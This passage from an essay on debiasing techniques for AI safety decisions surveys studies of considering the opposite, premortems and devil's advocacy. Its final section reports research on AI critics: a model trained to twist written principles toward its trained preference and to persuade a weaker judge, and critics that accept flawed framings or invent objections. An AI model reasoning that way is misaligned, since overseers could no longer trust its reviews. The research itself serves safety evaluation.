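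Reminders to be neutral have also failed when people had argued one side. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court, in groups with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as the judge. In most semesters they had 40 minutes or less with the case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. The student judges fell in between. In two of the six semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they were now giving their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect.

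Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this. Other experimenters have found that the bias persists after people give up the role, when they no longer have a reason to favour either side. Arguing for one side may lead people to build a coherent story, which they then believe. But this doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone who builds a one-sided case while she wants it to be true will still remember that case after she stops wanting it.

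The bias seems to enter while people read the evidence. In earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, students who read the whole file before learning their side showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Real parties to a crash know their side from the start, as do employees of a company about to release a model. They can't read the evidence before they have a stake, so a debiasing procedure for them has to work on people who already have one.

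### Predicting a ruling and judging what is fair

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the lawsuit experiment with 468 law students from 12 American law schools. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation. Each student worked online, acted as a lawyer for one side, and could win gift cards of up to $100 for guessing the award closely. Stark and Milyavsky asked the students separately what the judge would award and what settlement would be fair whatever the judge decided.

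Among students who didn't list weaknesses, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did. Among students who listed them, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards about $3,000 lower. This only weakly supports the procedure. The original gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so there may not have been much bias to remove, and the change between the groups is about as uncertain.

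The list hardly changed the judgments of fairness. The two sides differed by $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it. Students could apparently write down the problems with their client's case, consider them when predicting what a judge would do, and still think their client deserved as much as before.

A safety decision involves both kinds of question. "Will this safeguard stop most attempts at misuse?" asks for a prediction, which a later test could show to be wrong. "Is the remaining risk acceptable?" is closer to a question about fairness. If the result carries over, a team that lists the weaknesses in its case may make better predictions about the safeguard and still be just as willing to accept whatever risk is left. Answering the two questions separately would help keep a better answer to one from lending credibility to the other.

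Stark and Milyavsky also expected that students who dislike ambiguity would resist the procedure. Those students were more biased to begin with, but the researchers found no sign that the list helped them less.

### Lawyers with real cases

The least encouraging evidence comes from people with real stakes. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) followed 481 lawyers in 44 American states, each with a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. Some lawyers, chosen at random, gave reasons why they might fail before they estimated the probability. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the predictions with the outcomes.

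UCI News reports that the lawyers who were 86 to 100% confident of reaching their goals did so only 70% of the time. Neither experience nor listing reasons they might fail reduced this overconfidence.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people may resist debiasing more when they have more invested in the outcome. If so, AI developers could be harder to debias, but real stakes don't always prevent debiasing. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Stephen Hoch in which business students predicted how many job offers they would get and when. The students presumably cared about the answer, and considering how things might turn out differently still made them less overconfident.

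Timing may also matter. The business students in the lawsuit experiment listed weaknesses right after reading the file, while many of the lawyers had probably settled on a view of their case long before anyone asked them for reasons. Lawyers also routinely prepare for the other side's arguments, so they may have learned nothing new from being asked why they might lose.

The two studies also measured different things. A list could bring two opposing sides closer together without making either side's stated probabilities match how often it wins. In the lawyer study, only 481 of the 859 participants who made a prediction provided an outcome, mostly because courts had postponed the trials.

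Even so, this study deserves more weight than the student experiments as evidence of what happens at work, because it followed professionals with real clients and checked their predictions against real outcomes. *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) also found that legal advisers favoured their own side and that debiasing interventions didn't remove the bias.

### A registered report and an anchoring test

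In a 2023 registered report, psychologists compared three remedies for confirmation bias: asking people to consider the opposite, teaching them about bias, and appealing to social norms. They measured selective exposure (choosing to read material that agrees with you) and biased assimilation (judging such material more leniently). People who received no remedy showed both.

| Remedy | Selective exposure | Biased assimilation |
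|---|---|---|
| Consider-the-opposite | Little evidence of a reduction | No significant reduction |
| Teaching about bias | Little evidence of a reduction | No significant reduction |
| Social norms | Reduced | No significant reduction |

Lord and colleagues seemed to have corrected biased assimilation in 1984. The 2023 study found no significant effect, which doesn't prove that the procedure has none. But because the study was a registered report, it didn't need a positive result to be published, so its result should lower confidence in the 1984 finding by a fair amount.

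Consider-the-opposite has done better against anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,221 managers and employees in the British public sector. After seeing a high or low number, participants either decided how many days staff should have to answer emails from citizens or rated an employee's performance. Some first gave two reasons why the number was inappropriate, which reduced its influence. An exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context, and the researchers want the method tested in real workplaces.

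Participants had no obvious reason to want the number to be right, so this is evidence about mistaken judgment, not motivated judgment. It could still be useful for AI safety. A team writing a risk report for a new model often starts from the previous model's report. Taking five minutes to give two reasons why the earlier figure might not apply may keep the team from adjusting it too little.

### Training people in advance

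A company could also train its staff once and hope that they consider alternatives without a prompt. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried this on people whose work resembles AI risk assessment, in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They recruited 71 analysts who had contributed to one European country's official assessment of risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorism, along with 118 master's students in related programmes. The 56 analysts who gave usable answers were more than half of all such analysts in the country.

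All participants filled in a questionnaire before and after about 40 minutes of training. The training consisted of a 15-minute scripted lecture on biases and a group exercise called Carter Racing, a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The questionnaires tested whether people looked for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong or only for evidence that would support it. Scores ranged from 0, if none of a person's answers showed confirmation bias, to 1, if all of them did.

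Bias scores fell after the training by a similar amount in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout. But a lot of bias remained after the training, with average scores still above 0.35 for analysts and 0.45 for students.

Because everyone got the training, the study can't show that the training caused the improvement. People often do better on a test the second time. Those who started with the most bias also improved the most, which could mean that the training helped the people who needed it or only that extreme scores tend to move toward the average on a second test. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave half of each group the two questionnaires in reverse order, so an easier second questionnaire can't explain the drop in bias. An untrained group that answered both questionnaires would have addressed most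 of the other alternative explanations.

The study also didn't test real forecasts. Participants solved short reasoning problems within about an hour of a lecture on how people go wrong on such problems, and nobody had a stake in the answers. An analyst might learn to pick the right card in a logic puzzle and still be too lenient with a report her ministry wants to publish. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such training carries over to decisions outside the classroom, but this study didn't test that or how long the benefit lasts.

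Independently of the training, participants generally thought they were less biased than the average person, and their self-ratings had no detectable relation to their scores. So a team leader shouldn't excuse people from a debiasing procedure because they feel sure they don't need it.

### Listing the rival explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses applies a similar idea to more than one alternative. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA for intelligence analysts. The analyst makes a table with every plausible explanation across the top and each piece of evidence down the side. She takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it fits each explanation. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

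Suppose a model scores low on a test of a dangerous skill. It may lack the skill, the testers may have done too little to draw it out, or the model may have held back. The low score fits all three explanations, so it can't help the team choose between them, however reassuring it looks. A log showing that the model was making steady progress when it ran out of time would help, because it is evidence against the model lacking the skill.

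The table makes it harder to forget an explanation, but it doesn't stop anyone from filling in the cells the way they want. An analyst who hopes the model is safe could decide that "steady progress" was luck, or enter five versions of the same reassuring test as separate pieces of evidence. The table's main advantage over private reflection may be that a colleague can look at each mark and dispute it.

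Heerma van Voss and colleagues think structured techniques could add to the benefits of training. They also say few risk analysts use debiasing techniques, possibly because experts disagree about whether the techniques work.

### A form of words, and signs of going through the motions

A usable instruction would combine the question from the 1984 experiments with the list from the lawsuit experiment:

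> Before you tell anyone your conclusion, suppose the same test, run the same way, had given the opposite result. Write down what you would criticise about the test. Check whether each criticism also applies to the result you got. Then list the specific weaknesses in your own conclusion, and note anything you changed.

Suppose a team tests a safeguard with 200 harmful requests, and 3 get through. If 60 had got through, the team would probably have asked whether the requests were realistic and whether the graders had counted useless answers as harmful. It should ask the same questions about the actual result. It may find that the requests were clumsier than a real attacker's, so the safeguard looks better than it is. A team that hoped to expose a weak safeguard and saw 60 requests get through should likewise ask how it would have judged the test if only 3 had got through.

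The experimenters tested the question and the list separately, so combining them is only a reasonable guess, and so is the timing. In the lawsuit experiment, the list came before the negotiation, when nobody had yet defended a figure to the other side. The instruction doesn't set a number of weaknesses to list, partly because someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection may take that as a sign that her case is strong. Most of Stark and Milyavsky's students listed more than one weakness without a quota, and some listed four or five.

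The quality of the list of weaknesses is easier to judge than its effect. One law student representing the plaintiff wrote that the client hadn't seen a doctor until months after the accident, which is specific to the case and something the other side could use. "More testing would be valuable" could go into any safety report, which suggests that the list was written as a formality. Copying the list from the last model's report suggests the same, as does following every weakness with a rebuttal in the same sentence.

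It proves little if a team's conclusion stays the same after the exercise, because a sound conclusion should survive it. But if a team has done the exercise twenty times and has never changed an estimate, added a check or rewritten a claim, it is probably treating the exercise as a formality. People may also skip the exercise. Seven of Stark and Milyavsky's students listed no weaknesses although the instructions told them to, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A company that wants to know whether the procedure works on its own staff should count such people, since they may be the least willing to look for weaknesses.

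How frank the list is depends partly on who will read it. The students in the lawsuit experiment could be frank because neither their opponent nor the judge would see what they wrote. An engineer who expects a regulator or a court to read her list has a reason to choose harmless weaknesses. She could write a private list first and then decide with a colleague which points to publish, though they might then leave out the worst ones.

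## Assuming the plan has failed and explaining why

People who list the weaknesses in their own work may leave out the worst ones if a manager will read the list. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem partly to make such doubts easier to voice. The exercise starts from the premise that the plan has already failed, so nobody has to call it bad to take part.

### The order of the steps

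Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise for a team that has heard a plan but hasn't yet started on it:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For the next few minutes everyone writes, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about to avoid giving offence.
3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has recorded every reason.
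4. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The silent writing comes first because the first speaker influences everyone else. If a senior engineer opens by blaming the budget, other people start thinking about the budget, and someone with an odd technical worry may decide it isn't worth raising. Someone who has already written the worry down only has to read it out. Working alone also seems to produce a wider range of ideas. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together came up with fewer unique ideas than people who brainstormed separately.

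Klein doesn't explain why the project manager reads first. Presumably junior staff find it easier to criticise a plan after its owner has done so. Taking one reason from each person in turn also means nobody has to be the only critic.

Klein describes a team planning software for military air campaigns. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The story illustrates the method well, but Klein invented the method and chose the story, so it may not be typical.

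### More reasons, which may not be better reasons

Klein's article is also the source of the most repeated claim about premortems, which misreports a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. Klein credited it with showing that people become 30% better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened, but as the online chapter *The premortem* points out, the experimenters never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

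Listing more reasons for failure doesn't necessarily mean finding more real dangers. Suppose a team lists ten reasons, four of which are real dangers, then adds three that are all far-fetched. It has 30% more reasons, but it still knows about four real dangers and now has nine distractions instead of six. The mistaken version has spread to guidance for AI developers, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019).

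Gallop, Willy and Bischoff assessed the quality of the risks that teams identified in a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as "quality".

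The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the surprises that actually occurred, and the premortem teams did better at that too. This is the best evidence that premortems produce more *correct* reasons, but it is limited because the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams. Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison for this task, because its usual rules discourage criticism. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so it may not have been superior in all of them.

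Practitioners report similar benefits with less evidence. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the method for finding risks. But the reviewers were judging a technique their own colleagues had chosen to use.

### Confidence falls, then recovers

Experimenters have more often measured how confident people feel about a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list did.

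The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Some recovery is reasonable if the solutions are good, but nobody had carried them out. A team that finishes its premortem with a page of proposed fixes may feel nearly as safe as when it started, although the plan has not changed.

Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop among 53 students who judged a plan for responding to a possible breach of the university's email system. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. The effect was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no detectable difference to confidence.

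People may be harder to shift when the outcome matters to them. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate a 2004 finding that students became less overconfident about a coming exam after listing reasons they might do badly. This exercise isn't quite a premortem, because the students didn't have to assume they had failed. Still, the result is similar to that for the lawyers with real cases, who stayed overconfident after giving reasons they might lose.

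### Why a drop in confidence proves little about motivated reasoning

Suppose a safeguard has a 70% chance of holding up for a year. Staff who want to release the model put the chance at 85%, and staff who want to delay put it at 55%. Both groups do a premortem, and everyone's estimate falls by 15 points. The first group is now correct at 70%, but the second is at 40%, twice as far from the true figure as before. The groups are still 30 points apart, so their wishes affect their estimates as much as before. A company that tried the exercise only on its release team would wrongly conclude that it reduces motivated reasoning.

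In a premortem, people explain only why a plan failed, so it pushes everyone toward pessimism, including people who were already too pessimistic. None of these premortem experiments tested whether the procedure reduces motivated reasoning. That would require randomly assigning people to want opposite outcomes, as Babcock and colleagues did with plaintiffs and defendants, and measuring whether a premortem narrows the gap between their judgments.

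Stated confidence is also easy to change. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), people about to build spreadsheets put the chance of an error at 37% on average, while those who had first received a warning put it at 56%. The higher estimate may well have been more realistic, but nobody had built anything yet, so the warning can't have worked by making people examine their own spreadsheets more closely. Similarly, a student who has just spent five minutes imagining a disaster can guess that her next confidence rating is supposed to be lower.

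There is some evidence that people's wishes persist through a premortem and affect the reasons they give. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball playoffs (937 participants) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or tried to solve anagrams (85). Some then imagined that they had failed and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined succeeding, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

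The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. This may be partly accurate, since plans may fail for different reasons than they succeed. A basketball prediction, for example, often fails because a player gets injured. But the pattern is also convenient, because people who expect to fail only through bad luck have nothing to fix. An AI developer could likewise list reckless competitors and determined criminals without mentioning that it had cut its testing short.

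### Whether people decide better

Gandhi and colleagues also gave participants a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction. Those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so than the others. Participants worked alone and online, so the studies don't test Klein's main idea that a premortem helps reluctant people speak up in a team.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports a similar problem in ten real teams, with 68 members in total, during a year-long project. In premortems near the start, the teams gave an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Yet "surprisingly few teams revised their plans" to make the games simpler. So a team can correctly identify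 a risk and a way to prevent it but still not change its plan, even without a leader who ignores the list.

The most encouraging result comes from *Premortem light* (2016), in which 48 military cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. This is direct evidence of better performance, but a cadet has no reason to want a bad plan to pass, since she has to carry it out and will learn within minutes whether it works. Someone who approves a model for release may not find out for months, and other people may suffer most of the harm.

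No controlled trial of premortems on real decisions seems to have come out between 2024 and 2026. Sheedy's *The Consequences People Don't See Coming (But Probably Should)* describes the closest study, in which Christopher Rodriguez and Daniel Oppenheimer at Carnegie Mellon University tested a related exercise. Participants rated solutions to six everyday problems, such as a campus alcohol ban to curb heavy drinking, and one solution of their own to office theft. They then listed two good and two bad consequences of each solution and rated them all again. Their ratings changed, even for their own ideas. This is promising for people who have to judge their own work, although the new ratings weren't necessarily better.

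Gandhi's project, which she and her colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022, might have filled part of the gap. On her 2023 CV, Gandhi listed a manuscript under a new title, *Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, with a final field experiment in progress. On her 2025 CV, the project appears only under awards and talks. The full paper apparently hasn't come out, and outsiders can't tell whether the field experiment found nothing or never finished.

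Premortems produce more reasons why a plan might fail, and one good experiment suggests that some of the extra reasons are correct. They also lower confidence, at least for a while. The evidence that they improve decisions is weak and mixed, and nobody has tested them on AI safety judgments.

### A premortem on a model release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March and holds a premortem a month earlier. "The release went badly" is too vague to explain, so the leader reads out a specific event:

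> It is 14 September. A criminal group has used our model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has cancelled surgery for three days. We have confirmed that the model carried out most of the break-in.

Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure. Patty McDermott of the research organisation MITRE, who has published tips on running premortems, allows two minutes for this, and the whole exercise can take less than half an hour. She also advises leaders to push for more than answers like "budget, time, or management". In an AI safety judgment, "weak safeguards" would be too general, but a colleague can check "We only tested requests that asked for the whole attack at once".

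The team then sorts the causes by who controls them and assigns each one a check, an owner and a date. It also writes down in advance which check results would change the plan, for the same reason that a preregistration needs an action row.

| Cause | Who controls it | Check | Owner and date | Result that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers split the job into harmless-looking requests, which we never tested | The team | Two outside testers spend a week trying split requests | Safeguards lead, 12 February | A complete attack gets through: delay the release |
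| Our hacking test stopped the model too early | The team | Rerun every task that hit the time limit, with triple the time | Evaluation lead, 10 February | The score reaches the danger threshold: delay the release |
| An alert about the attackers' account sat unread all weekend | The team | Send a fake alert on a Saturday night and time the response | Operations lead, 15 February | Nobody responds within an hour: staff the weekends before release |
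| Someone published free software that made the model a better hacker | Outsiders | Repeat the hacking test every month with the best public tools | Evaluation engineer, first run 1 April | The score reaches the danger threshold: restrict access |
| The hospital hadn't fixed a known flaw in its software | Outsiders | Ask a hospital security group how long such fixes usually take | Policy lead, 20 February | Fixes take longer than the planned trial period: extend the trial |

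The sorting responds to what Gandhi and colleagues found. If nearly every cause belongs to outsiders, the leader can ask for a second round in which people name only things the team did or failed to do. She can also ask what the team could have done about each outside cause. For example, the company can't repair a hospital's software, but it can decide how many people get access before the hospital does. Nobody has tested whether sorting the causes corrects the bias. The owners and dates address the failure that Roose and colleagues saw, and are also untested. If the company also writes a safety case, some of these causes will be defeaters, meaning doubts that would break a step of its argument.

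If a team asks a language model to write the list, people should write their own reasons first, just as they write before the manager speaks. They also shouldn't assume that the model knows which factors matter most. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which questions their own forecasts would depend on. It compared the predictions with the points on which many finished forecasts disagreed, and the two matched less often than a random shuffle would. The forecasts covered subjects such as basketball games and a possible airline bankruptcy, and most of the models were small, so a stronger model might do better on a release.

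A team that leans toward delay needs a different failure to explain. Its leader could tell members to assume that it is September, that outside tests have found the model no better at hacking than existing free tools, and that hospitals have gone six months without its help in finding security flaws. A team member might write that the earlier testers had given the model hints a real attacker wouldn't have, or that the graders had counted half-finished attacks as successes. The evaluation lead can check both explanations before the company decides to wait.

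## Telling someone to argue against the conclusion

In a premortem, everyone criticises the plan for a short time and then goes back to working on it. A company can also assign one person or a separate team to keep arguing against the conclusion until the decision is final. The Catholic Church has done this since the late sixteenth century, when Pope Sixtus V created the office of devil's advocate to collect every argument against declaring someone a saint.

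AI developers might call such a critic a red team, but people use that term for several activities. Some red teams attack a system, for example by trying to make a model explain how to build a weapon. Others role-play an adversary, such as a criminal gang planning how to use the model. Others argue against a judgment, for example by trying to show that the evidence doesn't support a report's conclusion that the safeguards are good enough. A 2004 US law uses "red team analysis" in this last sense, as Marchio (2023) notes in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a history of attempts to give American intelligence analysts an official critic.

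A critic of a judgment has only an argument, which the team can ignore or explain away, whereas a successful attack produces evidence anyone can check, such as the harmful answer. How people react to the critic therefore matters a great deal.

### Assigned critics on practice cases

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. In devil's advocacy, some members attacked the recommendation that others had made. In dialectical inquiry, they also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

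Both kinds of organised conflict produced better recommendations, and better assumptions behind them, than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. A company that judged its devil's advocate by a staff survey might therefore abolish a role that was improving its decisions.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same trade-off among middle managers, and the groups improved with practice. It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in a 1986 study, but *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found the reverse in 25 groups. The devil's advocacy groups did, however,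 take longer to make their plans.

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Judgment quality is a more useful measure than a count of arguments. But devil's advocacy also gives a discussion more structure, which may account for some of the benefit. The participants were mostly working on practice cases and had little reason to want one plan to win. An assigned critic can evidently improve an ordinary decision, but these experiments don't show whether one reduces motivated reasoning.

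### The same arguments from someone who means them

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two other people agreed with them that the amount should be low. In some groups, another person argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions.

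Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly prompted thoughts that supported their original view, while sincere dissent led people to think more widely. This experiment measured what people thought about, so it can't show whether their decisions improved.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate. Listeners knew that she agreed with her assigned argument, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. An argument seems to lose some of its force when listeners know it was assigned, even if they also know that the critic agrees with it, so doubts about her sincerity can't be the whole problem.

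Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey got a similar result with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They varied whether the members of three-person groups really disagreed at the start, and whether the group used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. That kind of search is close to one of the main ways motivated reasoning enters a safety judgment, although the experiment didn't measure the quality of the final choice.

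Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, did measure the final choice. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the best candidate looked worse than the rest. A group could reliably identify him only by pooling its members' information. The experimenters asked the students for their first choices and used these to form the groups.

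| First choices within the group | Groups that picked the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one of them was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one unanimous group compared their choices, saw that they matched, and stopped without exchanging any information.

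The gap between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The rise to 62% is much clearer, but the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would see through a misleading file, so the students who did may have been better at the task. The students also had no personal stake in which pilot got the job. Still, members of safety teams often hold different pieces of information too. One engineer may know that the hacking test ended too early and another that the model was close to finishing several tasks, facts that are alarming only when combined.

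A less biased discussion doesn't always lead to a better decision. Klocke (2007) trained groups to rely less on their members' initial preferences. The training reduced that bias, but the groups' decisions were no better.

### Why playing the part may fail, and why a company might still want it

Listeners may discount someone who is playing a part. Nemeth makes this point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she says that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. If an engineer gives a weak answer to an objection, a sincere critic will say that it doesn't settle the matter, but an assigned critic may feel she has done her job and move on, so the team never finds out how weak the answer was.

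The critic may also hold back because she has to keep working with the same people. Nemeth's compensation experiment couldn't detect this because the experimenters wrote the arguments. The gap between assigned and sincere critics could therefore be larger at work. Some of the American intelligence officials whose views Marchio reports had the opposite worry, that people in the role take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. A team can easily dismiss both kinds of objection.

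After listening to a devil's advocate, the team may feel that it has heard the other side. In Nemeth's earlier experiment, people responded to a devil's advocate mainly by finding more support for what they already thought. A safety team that did this would finish the exercise more confident, and could truthfully report that it had considered the opposing case.

A good reply is that a sincere dissenter is no use if she keeps quiet. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make the same point, and note that people in organisations often withhold their disagreement. *Devil's Advocacy*, an online guide to the technique, argues that an official role gives people permission to disagree and so reduces self-censorship. None of the experiments above tested this directly. Nemeth's experimenters arranged for the sincere dissenter to speak up every time, so they couldn't compare an assigned critic with a sincere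 one who says nothing. The comparison with consensus groups is closer to that situation, and there the assigned critics did help.

It therefore seems sensible to look for real disagreement first. Before a meeting, someone outside the team could privately ask each member for a risk estimate, then invite the person whose estimate is furthest from the majority's to make her case. The invitation gives her some protection, and she doesn't have to pretend to disagree. If everyone gives nearly the same estimate, the team can bring in an outsider who disagrees or, if it can't find such a person, assign a critic. General Daniel Graham, an intelligence official whom Marchio quotes, suggested "artificial" dissent particularly for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

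### AI models as critics

Some AI developers now ask models to criticise the developers' own safety judgments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 review one of the company's risk reports, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model has no career at stake and can read far more than a human reviewer can. But it may have biases of its own, and it may write a convincing review that misses the main problem.

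Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten language models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning with 8,558 human participants. In one of those studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation had moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The researchers tested whether the models' average answers varied across the versions of each study as people's had. The highest rank correlation for any model on any study was 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and most were much lower. Several models refused or failed to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons.

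So these models, which included small and older ones such as GPT-4o mini, didn't reproduce the human pattern. This is weak evidence that they are impartial, because the researchers hadn't given them a political identity and they had no obvious party to defend. A model could still favour a conclusion for reasons unrelated to party loyalty.

Training can create such a tendency. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model to prefer safe options over risky ones, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. In one example, the principles called for the option with the highest potential payoff. The model recommended the guaranteed option anyway, on the grounds that certainty was the highest reward. A model trained to prefer risk distorted cautious principles in the same way. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, but the term needn't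 imply that the model wishes for anything.

They then asked another small model to judge whether such answers followed the principles. In a small share of cases, the reasoning persuaded the judge to accept an answer that clearly broke them. The judge correctly marked the same answer as wrong when it saw it without the reasoning. Most of the leading models they tried could detect the faulty reasoning, so a strong judge is less likely to make this mistake. But a safety report also presents a conclusion with reasoning that its writers have worked hard to make persuasive.

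A critic seems to do better when it works through the problem itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics checked other models' solutions to problems such as visual puzzles. The critics had redone the work in 95 to 100% of the reviews where they reached the right verdict. In 85 to 100% of the reviews where they wrongly endorsed a solution, they had accepted the other model's framing of the problem and checked only whether the solution fitted it. They also sometimes invented objections to correct solutions.

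*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested error detection more directly. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, wrote nearly 10,000 reviews of research papers. The researchers had planted 145 errors in some of the papers. With an ordinary request for a review, both models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper's claims roughly doubled the number they found. Letting them see the figures made them worse at finding errors. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so the low detection rate may be out of date. The effect of the added sentence is more useful, because it suggests that a model asked for a review may not check anything unless someone tells it to.

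More objections don't necessarily make a better review. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) points out that a detailed, fluent review can miss the most important weakness, while a reviewer's short question may identify it. Even experts can struggle to judge objections to a safety argument. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes earlier work in which two safety experts rated such objections, called defeaters, written by a language model, and their ratings agreed only weakly. A company therefore learns very little by counting the defeaters its model produced.

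*ACT as Human* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to favour their own output, and found that criticism worked better when it came from a different model. The task was labelling data, which is much simpler than judging a risk report, but the finding is still a reason to have a competitor's model review the report as well.

Instructions can also make it too easy to approve. The prompt in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) asks a model to find problems and defeaters in a safety argument, but lets it skip those steps if it sees no issues and explain why the argument is perfect. Demanding ten objections would create the opposite problem, since the model might invent some. A better instruction would let the critic approve the report, but only after showing its work:

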